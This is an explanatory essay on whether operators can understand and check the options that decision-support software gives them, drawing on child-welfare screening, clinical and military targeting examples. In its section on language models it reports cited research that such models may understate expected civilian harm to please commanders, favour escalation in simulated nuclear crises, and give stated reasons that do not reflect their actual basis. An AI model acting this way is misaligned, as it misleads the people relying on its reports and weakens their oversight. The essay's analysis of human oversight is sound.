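# Decision-support systems and human competence: can operators understand and check the options an algorithm gives them?

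## What decision-support systems do and what it means to understand one

A decision-support system is software that turns data into analyses, rankings or recommendations for a person who formally makes the decision. Officers use these systems to choose targets, doctors to read scans, and caseworkers to choose which families to visit. These uses depend heavily on the belief that the person deciding can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Aviation safety researchers were among the first to doubt this, as automatic aids became common in cockpits. Physicians, lawyers and military analysts now debate it too.

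*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on American military software, describes a typical case. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby to produce a ranked list. For each site, the list shows a confidence level, the sources, and an estimate of the damage a strike would do to civilians and their surroundings. An analyst picks a site and asks for ways to strike it. If the target is about to move, the analyst can ask the system to recalculate the options using only the aircraft and weapons already in the area. The new option may have a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate.

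Even with all that information, the screen leaves out a lot. It may not show the sites that scored too low for the list, the calls nobody intercepted, or how much more weight the software gave to a civilian's post than to a photograph. A doctor examining a colon with a camera is in a similar position on a smaller scale. The software draws a box around tissue that may be a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctor can look more closely at the tissue in the box but sees no score for the tissue outside it, which may include a patch that fell just short of the threshold.

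The analyst and the doctor are both operators, people who receive a system's output and approve, change or reject it. The option set is what the operator still sees after the system has removed the rest, such as the sites on the list or the patches in boxes. The basis of an output is the data, rules and thresholds that produced it.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts navigation apps and shopping recommendations as decision-support systems because they also sift information and propose a choice. Holland Michel holds that such systems never decide, even when a person does exactly what the software proposes. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Medicine also has autonomous systems, such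 as software that screens diabetics for eye disease without a specialist reading the image at the point of care. The difference lies in what happens after the software produces its output, not in how sophisticated the software is, so the same target-recognition program could display targets to an operator or guide a missile.

Armed forces use decision support to process intelligence, select targets, plan operations and move supplies. Hospitals use it to help diagnose patients and to warn staff about those who may be getting worse. Benefit offices use it to flag claims for investigation, child-protection agencies use it to score hotline reports, and judges in some courts see its estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The word "support" can mislead in any of these settings. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the usual term but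 warn that it assumes the systems benefit the human decision-maker, and that is disputed.

### Four kinds of understanding

People who ask whether an operator "understands" a system may have any of four things in mind.

Part of understanding a decision-support system is knowing what its output means. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain means that rain falls on about seven in ten of the occasions that get such a forecast, but many people take it to mean rain over 70% of the city or for 70% of the day. The ICRC gives the hypothetical example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank. An officer who reads this also has to work out what the number means. It could mean that 85 of every 100 vehicles with that score turned out to be tanks in tests, or merely that the vehicle resembles the tanks in the training images, on a scale that nobody has compared with outcomes.

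An operator can learn when a system's output is reliable without knowing how the system works internally. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists limits that operators of military systems ought to know. Systems are prone to fail in settings unlike those their training data came from. Predictions based on physical laws deserve more trust than predictions about human behaviour, and no amount of data makes the enemy's next move certain. Such limits are hard to learn on the job. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how reliable the scores are across a whole population.

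Understanding a system also means knowing why it produced a particular output. When a navigation app sends a driver off the motorway, the driver can see the traffic jam marked in red ahead and know why. Operators can often find the reason with older, rule-based software too. A tool that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies one formula and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples, so there may be no formula for the operator to follow. According to Holland Michel's ICRC report, some of these systems can also give different outputs for the same input. Designers often supply an explanation, meaning anything the system shows about the basis of its output, such as highlighted regions of an image, source data or written reasons. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cautions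 that a written reason the software generates after the fact is another output that someone has to check.

The last kind of understanding is knowing how one would judge the case without the system. A driver who has lived in a town for thirty years can plan a route without a navigation app, and a doctor with this kind of understanding can find a polyp without the software marking it.

A person can have any of these and lack the others. Most drivers rightly trust the fuel gauge without knowing that a float in the tank moves the needle. A mechanic may know how the float works but not that a particular car's gauge sticks at a quarter full. A loan applicant who is told that the bank refused them because of a short credit history knows the reason, but not how often such refusals are mistaken. An experienced endoscopist, the specialist who examines the colon with a camera, may need no help finding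 polyps and still not know why the software drew its box where it did.

Whether operators can understand the options is therefore four questions, and the evidence may support different answers to them. This also means that operators can check a recommendation in more than one way. They can form a separate judgement and compare the two, rely on the system's record in similar cases, or inspect the basis for the recommendation and find, for example, that a satellite photograph is three weeks old. Each method requires different knowledge, as well as time and information beyond the recommendation itself.

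### Following and rejecting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on decision support in hiring, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on work she did with Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that contradict it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. If a system draws boxes around suspected polyps, a doctor who removes healthy tissue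 because it is boxed makes an error of commission, and a doctor who misses a polyp because it has no box makes an error of omission. The error of omission is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Greengrass therefore insists that a clinician must not take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well.

People can also rely on a system too little. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis from an AI system, which could lead to a preventable death. Any rejection of correct advice counts as under-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the narrower case in which a person rejects correct advice because it comes from a system. A doctor may also reject good advice out of confidence in a first impression, and would have rejected it from a colleague too, so evidence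 of under-reliance is not necessarily evidence of algorithm aversion.

Calibrated reliance lies between the two errors and means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers often call this "appropriate reliance", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires a person both to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A person may do the first without the second, as when an official suspects a score is wrong but lets it stand.

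To measure this, experimenters usually record the person's judgement before and after the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the first judgement and the advice conflict and one of them is correct.

| First judgement | System's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
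| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Among cases where a person's first judgement is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person stands firm. Among cases where the first judgement is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans. In 20 of them she starts out wrong and the system is right, and she switches in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another 10 she starts out right and the system is wrong, and she stands firm in only 4, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. She gained 15 correct readings and lost 6, so her accuracy improved. But she gave up the right answer in most of the cases where the system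 wrongly contradicted her. An average score would conceal this, so whether the system helps her and whether she can catch its mistakes need to be assessed separately.

Following one wrong recommendation does not prove that an operator's trust in a system is poorly calibrated. If the system is right nine times in ten and the operator cannot spot the tenth case, following it every time may be the operator's best policy, even though it does not involve checking the recommendations.

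An override is an operator's decision to go against the system's recommendation. Because overrides are easy to count, people often use them as a sign that operators are still thinking for themselves. But a low rate may mean that the system is excellent or that the operator is inattentive, and a high rate may mean that the operator has sharp judgement or is simply averse to the system.

Unlike the terms above, which concern single decisions, deskilling happens over months or years. It is the loss of an ability through not exercising it. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on precision medicine, describes the usual account, in which clinicians hand tasks to automated systems and lose the repetition and correction that maintained their skills. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a looser definition, under which "reduced opportunities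 to exercise particular skills" already count as deskilling. That definition describes the supposed cause, and researchers still have to measure whether the loss follows. Greengrass distinguishes two related harms: never-skilling, where a trainee who always had the system never acquires the ability, and mis-skilling, where a clinician absorbs the system's errors into later reasoning. Any of the three would damage the fourth kind of understanding, the ability to judge a case unaided.

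### Formal approval and informed checking

Officials often answer worries about these systems by pointing to the "human in the loop", a person who must approve an output before anything happens. (A human "on the loop" watches a process that runs by itself and can step in.) The phrase describes a person's position in a procedure, but not what that person knew, looked at or had time to consider. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that, in targeting, having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

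One approver may have read the sources, compared them with a second report and concluded that the site is a weapons store. Another may have seen a high score and approved the option. The log would record both approvals in the same way. The ICRC calls the second case a "rubber stamp", and Holland Michel explains in a report how a system can push people towards it. Several analysts once handled separate steps, and each could object. The software merges those steps into a single plan that the person at the end can only accept or refuse. That person must then judge whether to trust the system, which gets harder the more steps the plan contains.

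American policy nevertheless relies on formal approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. They think this presumption is false because the system has framed the choice before the human considers it.

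In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on them in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). One criterion, as worded in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software must be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that clinicians may not have time for such a review when a decision is time-critical, although the agency has not settled which decisions are time-critical.

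To make an informed check of an option, an operator needs a basis they can inspect or another source to compare, the knowledge to use it, enough time, and real freedom to refuse, none of which is required for formal approval.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can establish what an operator would need in order to check a given output and why the operator may be unable to get it, but not how often real operators fail.

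In a controlled experiment, the experimenter knows the right answer, plants wrong advice and compares people who received it with people who did not, so a difference between the groups has a clear cause. But these experiments are less realistic than clinical practice. Sánchez notes that an experiment may contain far more errors than any system in clinical use and that the answers have no real consequences, so it can prove that people are susceptible to wrong advice without showing how much harm follows in a clinic.

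To study deskilling, researchers need a different design, in which they measure people's unaided work before and after a period of using the system. Without a comparison group, they cannot tell whether a fall in performance came from using the system or from a change in the patients or the season. A study of a few months also cannot show whether a loss of skill lasts.

Records from deployed systems cover many real decisions and show how often caseworkers or doctors overrode a recommendation. They rarely include the reason for the override, and often nobody learns what the right decision was. For example, if an agency does not visit a family, it may never find out what a visit would have revealed.

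Investigations of military use look most closely at the decisions with the highest stakes, and some reconstruct what a crew saw minute by minute. But inquiries tend to follow disasters, and much of what the public knows about recent systems comes from journalists and unnamed sources. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the reported cases and acknowledge that it is difficult to establish a system's role in any particular use of force without privileged access.

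## How a system filters data and frames options

Software usually processes data in several steps before an operator sees any options, and each step removes some of the information. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work that automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so an operator may have full control over the final action but very little over the three stages that lead to it.

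Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of possible abuse or neglect made to its child-protection hotline. The tool is a useful example because the county has published much of its design. The operator is a call screener, who decides with a supervisor whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out").

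The design of military systems is harder to establish. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that armed forces keep many details secret and that outsiders often have to make educated guesses from vendors' claims, press reports and leaked documents.

### Collecting and joining records

When someone calls the hotline, the screener takes down the allegation, checks the names against official databases and adds other people in the household. The tool then looks up the county's existing records on them, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. The developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 past referrals, with 800 data features available for each (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

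This stage leaves out anything that public offices did not record. The county may have a record of a father's arrest but probably has none of the grandmother who moved in last month to help, or of a therapist the family paid for privately. The county and its developers chose to rely on existing records. A screener may know in general that the score has this limit, but can't tell from it what is missing for a particular family.

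The filtering solves a real problem. Before the county had the tool, screeners could open these records but could not read and make sense of all of them, and different screeners made inconsistent decisions. According to the county, screeners sent investigators to nearly 50% of the families at lowest risk and closed a quarter of the reports about those at highest risk. Those risk levels appear to come from the model, so the figures are better evidence that screeners disagreed with the model than that they were wrong.

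A military sensor may discard data before anyone sees it. Holland Michel's ICRC report describes remote sensors that run target-detection software and send back only the parts of a feed that seem relevant, to save bandwidth. An analyst who wants to know what the software ignored may have no footage to check. Sensors may also be unable to detect hidden objects, so an empty area on the map does not prove that nobody is there.

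Combining data sources creates further uncertainty. Palantir, an American software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Each source has its own errors, and the combined picture can be less certain than any one of them. Early in the Iraq War, for example, American forces often used target coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres, though such a coordinate looks like an exact point on a map.

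### Choosing labels and calculating scores

Developers need past cases with known outcomes to train a model. Allegheny County wanted to identify children at risk of serious abuse, but much abuse is never officially recorded. The first version of its tool therefore predicted two substitutes: whether someone would refer the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home. The developers later dropped the referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse, such as a quarrelsome neighbour making a second referral.

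The current model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Removal is closer to serious harm, but children can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and courts can remove children wrongly. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A screener who takes this literally will misread the score even if the model predicts removals perfectly.

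*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that developers' design decisions effectively act as policy choices outside democratic oversight. The county tried to avoid this by consulting the community, commissioning an ethical review and paying outside evaluators. But the screeners who answer calls still have to work with an outcome that other people chose.

Image-recognition systems also depend on labels. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people helped label and sort data for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by looking for objects in drone footage. An analyst who sees the word "truck" on a screen cannot tell how those people labelled a truck half hidden under a tree, or whether they agreed.

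Software also needs assumptions to interpret measurements. It can count the calls between two phones exactly, but to treat those calls as evidence that two people belong to the same organisation, it must assume that each phone has one user and that frequent calls indicate membership. Skynet, an American surveillance program described in documents that *The Intercept* published in 2015, used phone metadata from Pakistan to score people as possible terrorist couriers. According to the ICRC report, it gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than it gave many actual members. Reporters who interview members of an armed group may visit the same places and call the same people as those members do.

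An older missile-warning tool may use only size, altitude, speed and trajectory, so an operator can learn its assumptions. But a machine-learning system's assumptions lie in millions of numerical settings that nobody wrote individually. Small changes in how people collect the data can also cause large errors. Holland Michel cites a 2021 *Defense One* report on an Air Force targeting program whose success rate seemed to be 90% but was closer to 25%.

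A survey in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) found that most screeners understood how the score works. Yet in later interviews, reported in the county's 2024 paper, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much weight each item had. Both findings can be true if screeners knew how to read a score but not how the tool calculated it. Some staff ran the tool again with slightly different data to see what would happen, but this reveals only the effect of the inputs that a screener can change.

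### Setting a threshold

Suppose a benefits office uses a system to score 100,000 claims for signs of fraud, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Someone has to set the threshold score above which a caseworker looks at a claim. With a low threshold, the system finds 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 honest ones. With a high threshold, it finds 70% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 0.2% of the honest ones.

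| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,980 | 198 |
| Total flags | 2,880 | 898 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 78% |
| Fraudulent claims left unseen | 100 | 300 |
| Checking time at ten minutes each | 480 hours | 150 hours |
| Checking time at twenty seconds each | 16 hours | 5 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 1,982 flags, of which 200 are right. For each extra fraud it finds, the office wrongly flags about nine honest claimants and spends about 100 minutes on checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the fraud costs and what a wrong flag does to a claimant. An agency looking for children in danger might accept far more wrong flags, and an air force choosing targets should accept far fewer.

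Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. The loose threshold sorts 97.9% of the claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would sort 99% correctly, because 99% of the claims are honest.

The strict threshold makes the system look better to a caseworker. Almost four in five flags turn out to be right, so she has good reason to trust them. But the system now misses three times as many fraudulent claims, and none of those appears on her screen, so she can't use her experience with flagged claims to judge how well the system handles the rest.

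The office could look for missed fraud by checking a random sample of unflagged claims, but this takes a lot of work. Under the loose threshold, 100 of the 97,120 unflagged claims are fraudulent. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one fraudulent claim on average, and checking the sample at ten minutes per claim would take 167 hours. Even if a manager found no fraud in the sample, the system could still have missed some.

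The time allowed for each flag matters as much as the number of flags. One person needs twelve 40-hour weeks to check 2,880 claims at ten minutes each, but only two working days at twenty seconds each. In ten minutes, a caseworker might compare the claimant's payslips with the income on the form, while twenty seconds is enough only to read the name and the score and click a button. Holland Michel argues that estimates that military software could cut the time needed to find and analyze a target from hours to minutes depend on the assumption that people will not need more time to check the output of a more complex system.

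A threshold can also work well in one place and badly in another. If another town has only 100 fraudulent claims among 100,000, the loose threshold will find 90 of them and wrongly flag 1,998 honest claims. Only 4% of the flags will be right, although the software and its error rates are the same. A caseworker who moved there from the first town would need to trust each flag much less.

In Allegheny County, a score of 18 to 20 puts a report under a "high-risk protocol" if at least one child in the household is younger than 16. A score of 1 to 12 puts it under a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven. These rules are simple enough for a screener to memorise, unlike the calculation that produces the score. The county's leaders have changed the rules over time, partly in response to staff and new data.

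### Ranking cases and proposing an action

Many systems then rank the remaining cases. A benefits caseworker who spends ten minutes on each flagged case can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the ranking determines which 48 of the 2,880 she sees first. If the office runs out of time, the ranking also determines which cases nobody checks.

Software has to put unlike things on one scale to rank them. Military planning tools assign numbers to qualities such as the importance of a target or the vulnerability of something worth protecting. Two officers might have good reasons to disagree about whether a bridge matters more than a fuel depot, but the list has only one order. The plan also depends on the goal the tool is set to pursue. Holland Michel gives the example of a tool set to put speed above everything else, which would be unsuitable where civilians are present and reducing the risk to them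 should be the priority. An officer who sees only the finished plan may not know that the tool was set to prioritize speed.

Sometimes nobody deliberately chose the priority. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may accidentally reward a system for the wrong thing during training. The system could then rank less important targets first because they are easier to confirm. An officer who checked the top of the list would find real targets and might have no reason to suspect the ranking.

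Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish between descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems, although one product may do all three. If a convoy is moving along a road, a descriptive system marks it on a map, a predictive one estimates where it is going, and a prescriptive one recommends where to intercept it. An officer who receives only the recommendation may not learn that the software rated two destinations almost equally likely and based the plan on one of them.

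Operators can sometimes set the rules themselves. Palantir claims that MetaConstellation sends alerts when user-defined conditions occur. Wood and colleagues treat this as a company claim and note that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. If the feature works as Palantir describes, the officer who set an alert knows why it appeared, but the officer on the next shift may not unless the first one left a note.

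In Allegheny County, the software proposes a decision, but staff decide whether to open an investigation. The county withholds the score from the investigator so that it cannot directly influence the finding. The investigator has to form an opinion from the home visit and the other evidence.

### Framing the choice on the screen

Framing is presenting the same facts in a way that can change what people choose. A patient may be more likely to refuse an operation if the surgeon says that 10 out of 100 people die than if the surgeon says that 90 out of 100 survive. Wood and colleagues argue that framing effects can undermine careful judgement in decision-support systems generally. Examining a display's design can show which option it might steer operators towards, but not how many operators it will influence.

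One way a system frames options is by setting a default. When a report falls under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, the software sets the decision to "screen in", and under the low-risk protocol it sets it to "screen out". A supervisor can change either. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) stresses that the high-risk default does not require an investigation. *AI Mismatches* (2025), however, calls it a "mandatory screen-in" and notes that supervisors who disagree must use a separate override process. In both descriptions the supervisor can reject the default, but this takes more effort than accepting it.

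Labels and colours can exaggerate small differences and hide larger ones. Under the high-risk protocol, the screener sees the label instead of the number, so reports that scored 18 and 20 look the same, while reports that scored 17 and 18 look quite different. A display that marks cases red, amber or green has the same effect. Categories are quick to read and prevent people from attaching too much meaning to a one-point difference within a category, but an operator cannot see which cases only just reached the threshold.

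A single score can also leave unclear which person and which outcome it refers to. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the second version of the model, describes a family whose two children were scored by the first version. The older child scored 12 for removal from home and 15 for another referral. The younger scored 7 and 11. The screener received only the number 15, which did not show which child it described or whether it predicted removal or another referral.

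Most scores also appear without any sign of how uncertain they are. Suppose two systems each display 85% because that share of their past recommendations was right. One was right in 17 of 20 cases, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The other has a record of 20,000 cases, so its true rate is almost certainly within a percentage point of 85%. An operator should treat the two differently but sees the same number. Showing uncertainty is not always simple, however. Uncertainty about a vehicle's position and uncertainty about its speed need different measures, and Holland Michel notes that there are no generally accepted standards for presenting them.

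A list of options may also leave out the choice to do nothing. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example of a target that is about to move, every option the system generates pairs an aircraft or other platform with a weapon, so the officers must remember for themselves that they could let the target go. American military guidance cited by the ICRC recognises "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Software can present this choice explicitly. Allegheny's screeners always have the option to close a report, and the county says staff may also offer services to a family without opening an investigation.

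### Correct calculations from false records

Suppose a military database still lists a building as a barracks, although the soldiers left years ago and it is now a clinic. The software may correctly locate the building, measure its distance from other military sites, select a suitable weapon and estimate the damage, and still recommend an attack on a clinic.

An engineer who inspected the model would find nothing wrong, because the same model would give a sensible answer if the database entry were true. Tests would not reveal the problem either, unless they included that building and someone had checked who was using it. The confidence score could also mislead, since a 95% match between a satellite photograph and the entry may mean only that both refer to the same building. Even an accurate explanation of the system's reasoning would not help much, because the reason given would be that the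 building is a barracks.

To catch the error, someone needs to know where the record came from, when anyone last confirmed it and who has changed it since. Software can drop this information when it merges databases. One database might contain the entry "barracks, last confirmed 2016", while the merged version keeps only "barracks". If three other databases copied the original entry, the analyst may mistake the four matching records for independent confirmations.

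Missing records can be as dangerous as false ones, because an operator who sees no warning symbol on a map cannot tell whether the site is unprotected or the list of protected sites is absent. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the ICRC report, the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban compound partly because personnel had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system.

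A correct result can also go out of date within minutes. Holland Michel reports that current tools for estimating civilian damage are generally static, so someone must run them again when new information arrives. If a bus stops outside the target twenty minutes after an estimate, the figure may be wrong, but the display will still show it until someone reruns the tool.

Enemies may supply false data, for example by broadcasting fake radio signals. CSET adds that even genuine data may give a distorted picture, because armed forces have more sensors in some places than in others. An area may seem to contain more enemy activity only because more sensors cover it.

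Allegheny's screeners worried about a similar problem. In the county's survey, only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters thought it could not account for a family's particular circumstances, such as services that were already improving the situation. An accurate record of a past crisis may not reflect such changes.

Screeners can catch some of these errors because they also have the caller's account. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county intended the tool especially for calls that provide insufficient or inconclusive information. Screeners therefore have the least information for checking the score in the cases where it adds the most.

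### What language models change

Early decision-support systems in the 1970s relied heavily on decision trees, sequences of questions that led to a recommendation. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions, can now summarise reports, suggest courses of action and write reasons for them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. That does not establish which of these tasks Claude performs there.

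A summary saves time by leaving things out. Suppose an analyst has forty reports about a village. Thirty-nine describe armed men at a compound, and in the fortieth a local driver reports that the men left on Tuesday and families have moved in. A two-paragraph summary might omit the driver's report, although it matters most. The summary might also turn "one source believes" into a plain statement of fact.

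Filtering by a language model is harder to inspect than filtering by a threshold. If an office announces that it ignored every score below 70, anyone can look at the cases between 65 and 70. When a language model summarizes forty reports for an analyst, there is no comparable line between the details it kept and those it dropped, and a second summary may keep different ones. The analyst can check the summary against the originals, but it saves her no time if she has to read all forty.

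Language models may also change how software produces options. A conventional planning tool works with resources, limits and goals that someone has entered, so an officer can at least ask what those settings were. A language model can write a plausible plan from a short request without anyone stating how much weight to give speed, ammunition or civilian lives. If asked, it may list the priorities behind the plan, but that list is also generated text and may not match what actually produced the plan.

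Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe two ways such plans could mislead commanders. A model's output may match what people seem to want to hear, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which language models under time pressure strongly tended to recommend escalation. These failures come from experiments, and the memo presents them as plausible risks for military systems, not as events that have happened in war.

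Written reasons pose a different problem because people are used to judging an argument by how well it reads. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. An officer who sees "barracks, 85%" may wonder what the number means. If she reads a fluent paragraph about vehicle movements and radio traffic, she may feel that she has already reviewed the evidence, even if the paragraph doesn't reflect the real basis of the recommendation.

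However, language models could make some checks easier. Palantir claims that MetaConstellation's users can ask questions in ordinary language to clarify an output. An officer could ask when anyone last confirmed that a building was a barracks and get an answer faster than by searching the database. This would work only if the officer thought to ask, the database contained the date and the model retrieved it correctly.

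## Arguments on whether people can check what they cannot follow

An error like the false barracks entry can pass through every automated step, so many organisations count on the operator to catch it. Psychologists doubted that operators could do this long before machine learning became common. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away the practice and information people need to step in. Philosophers later made a similar argument about moral judgement, and computer scientists worried about models that nobody can read. Others reply that people sensibly rely on things they do not understand, as a doctor may rely on a blood test, and that a good track record is enough to justify doing so.

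### The operator who no longer practises

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over if it failed. She thought both tasks were harder than they looked.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. The expert also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and the job then probably needs more skill than usual.

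The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, much as people forget a school subject after the exam. To take over, he also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to answer an alarm at once has no time for that.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

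Even an alert and well-practised operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". He can't repeat its calculations in time, so he can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, so if he disagrees with it, it is unclear why anyone should prefer his judgement.

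Not all of this applies to decision support. A benefits caseworker doesn't have to steady a chemical process within seconds and can often leave a difficult file until the next day. She also opens every file on her list, so she isn't just waiting for a rare alarm. But if 98 of every 100 recommendations are right, reading the files may come to feel like watching a dial that never moves. She also loses practice at working from the documents if she now starts from a score.

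Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, doctors who learned to find polyps before the software arrived may supervise it well, but their students may never acquire the same ability. Supervision could then get worse even if the software stayed the same.

She suggested ways to keep operators in practice without giving up automation. They could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Plants whose machinery rarely fails may need to spend the most on training,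 because their operators get the least practice.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver usually knows there is a lorry behind the car, but a passenger who has just looked up from a phone does not. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that automation makes operators more like passengers. The more tasks a system handles and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum and attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of attention and a lack of involvement in the task.

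One review Endsley cites found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem is real, but not that automation made flying more dangerous, because the count leaves out the accidents automation prevented. She also describes the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome worse when something unusual happens.

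Operators could compensate by paying more attention when a system is likely to struggle, but only if they realised they had lost track. In an analysis of 37 studies, Endsley found very little correlation between people's awareness and their estimates of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both answers may be accurate, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more but may also start daydreaming.

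Machine learning makes it harder for operators to know what to expect from a system. They learn from experience where it does well, and that knowledge goes out of date when the system changes. People also tend to start from a recommendation and look for evidence that agrees with it. An analyst who reads "barracks" before she opens a photograph may mistake a row of parked vans for army transport. Her reading is then influenced by the recommendation, even though the photograph itself is independent evidence.

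One response is to split the task between the person and the computer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes arrangements of this kind, which are meant to keep the operator involved. For example, an analyst might mark the buildings she considers military before the software shows its own list.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that soldiers also need practice to judge whether an attack is justified. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as honesty by repeatedly acting on them. Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice.

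Vallor imagines a cyber-defence system that must ask a supervisor before it counter-attacks a network it blames for an intrusion. The supervisor has to decide whether the response is proportionate and whether the system has blamed the right network. She argues that he can do this well only if he has made similar decisions himself and learned from the results and from experts' corrections. If software now makes all such decisions, he cannot get that experience.

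Vallor's other example is an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets. It tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders, and its developers suggested that it might outperform human assessors. Vallor asks what moral skill an officer would still exercise if software also decided whether to kill or capture a target. The officer's job might shrink to passing instructions down the chain of command.

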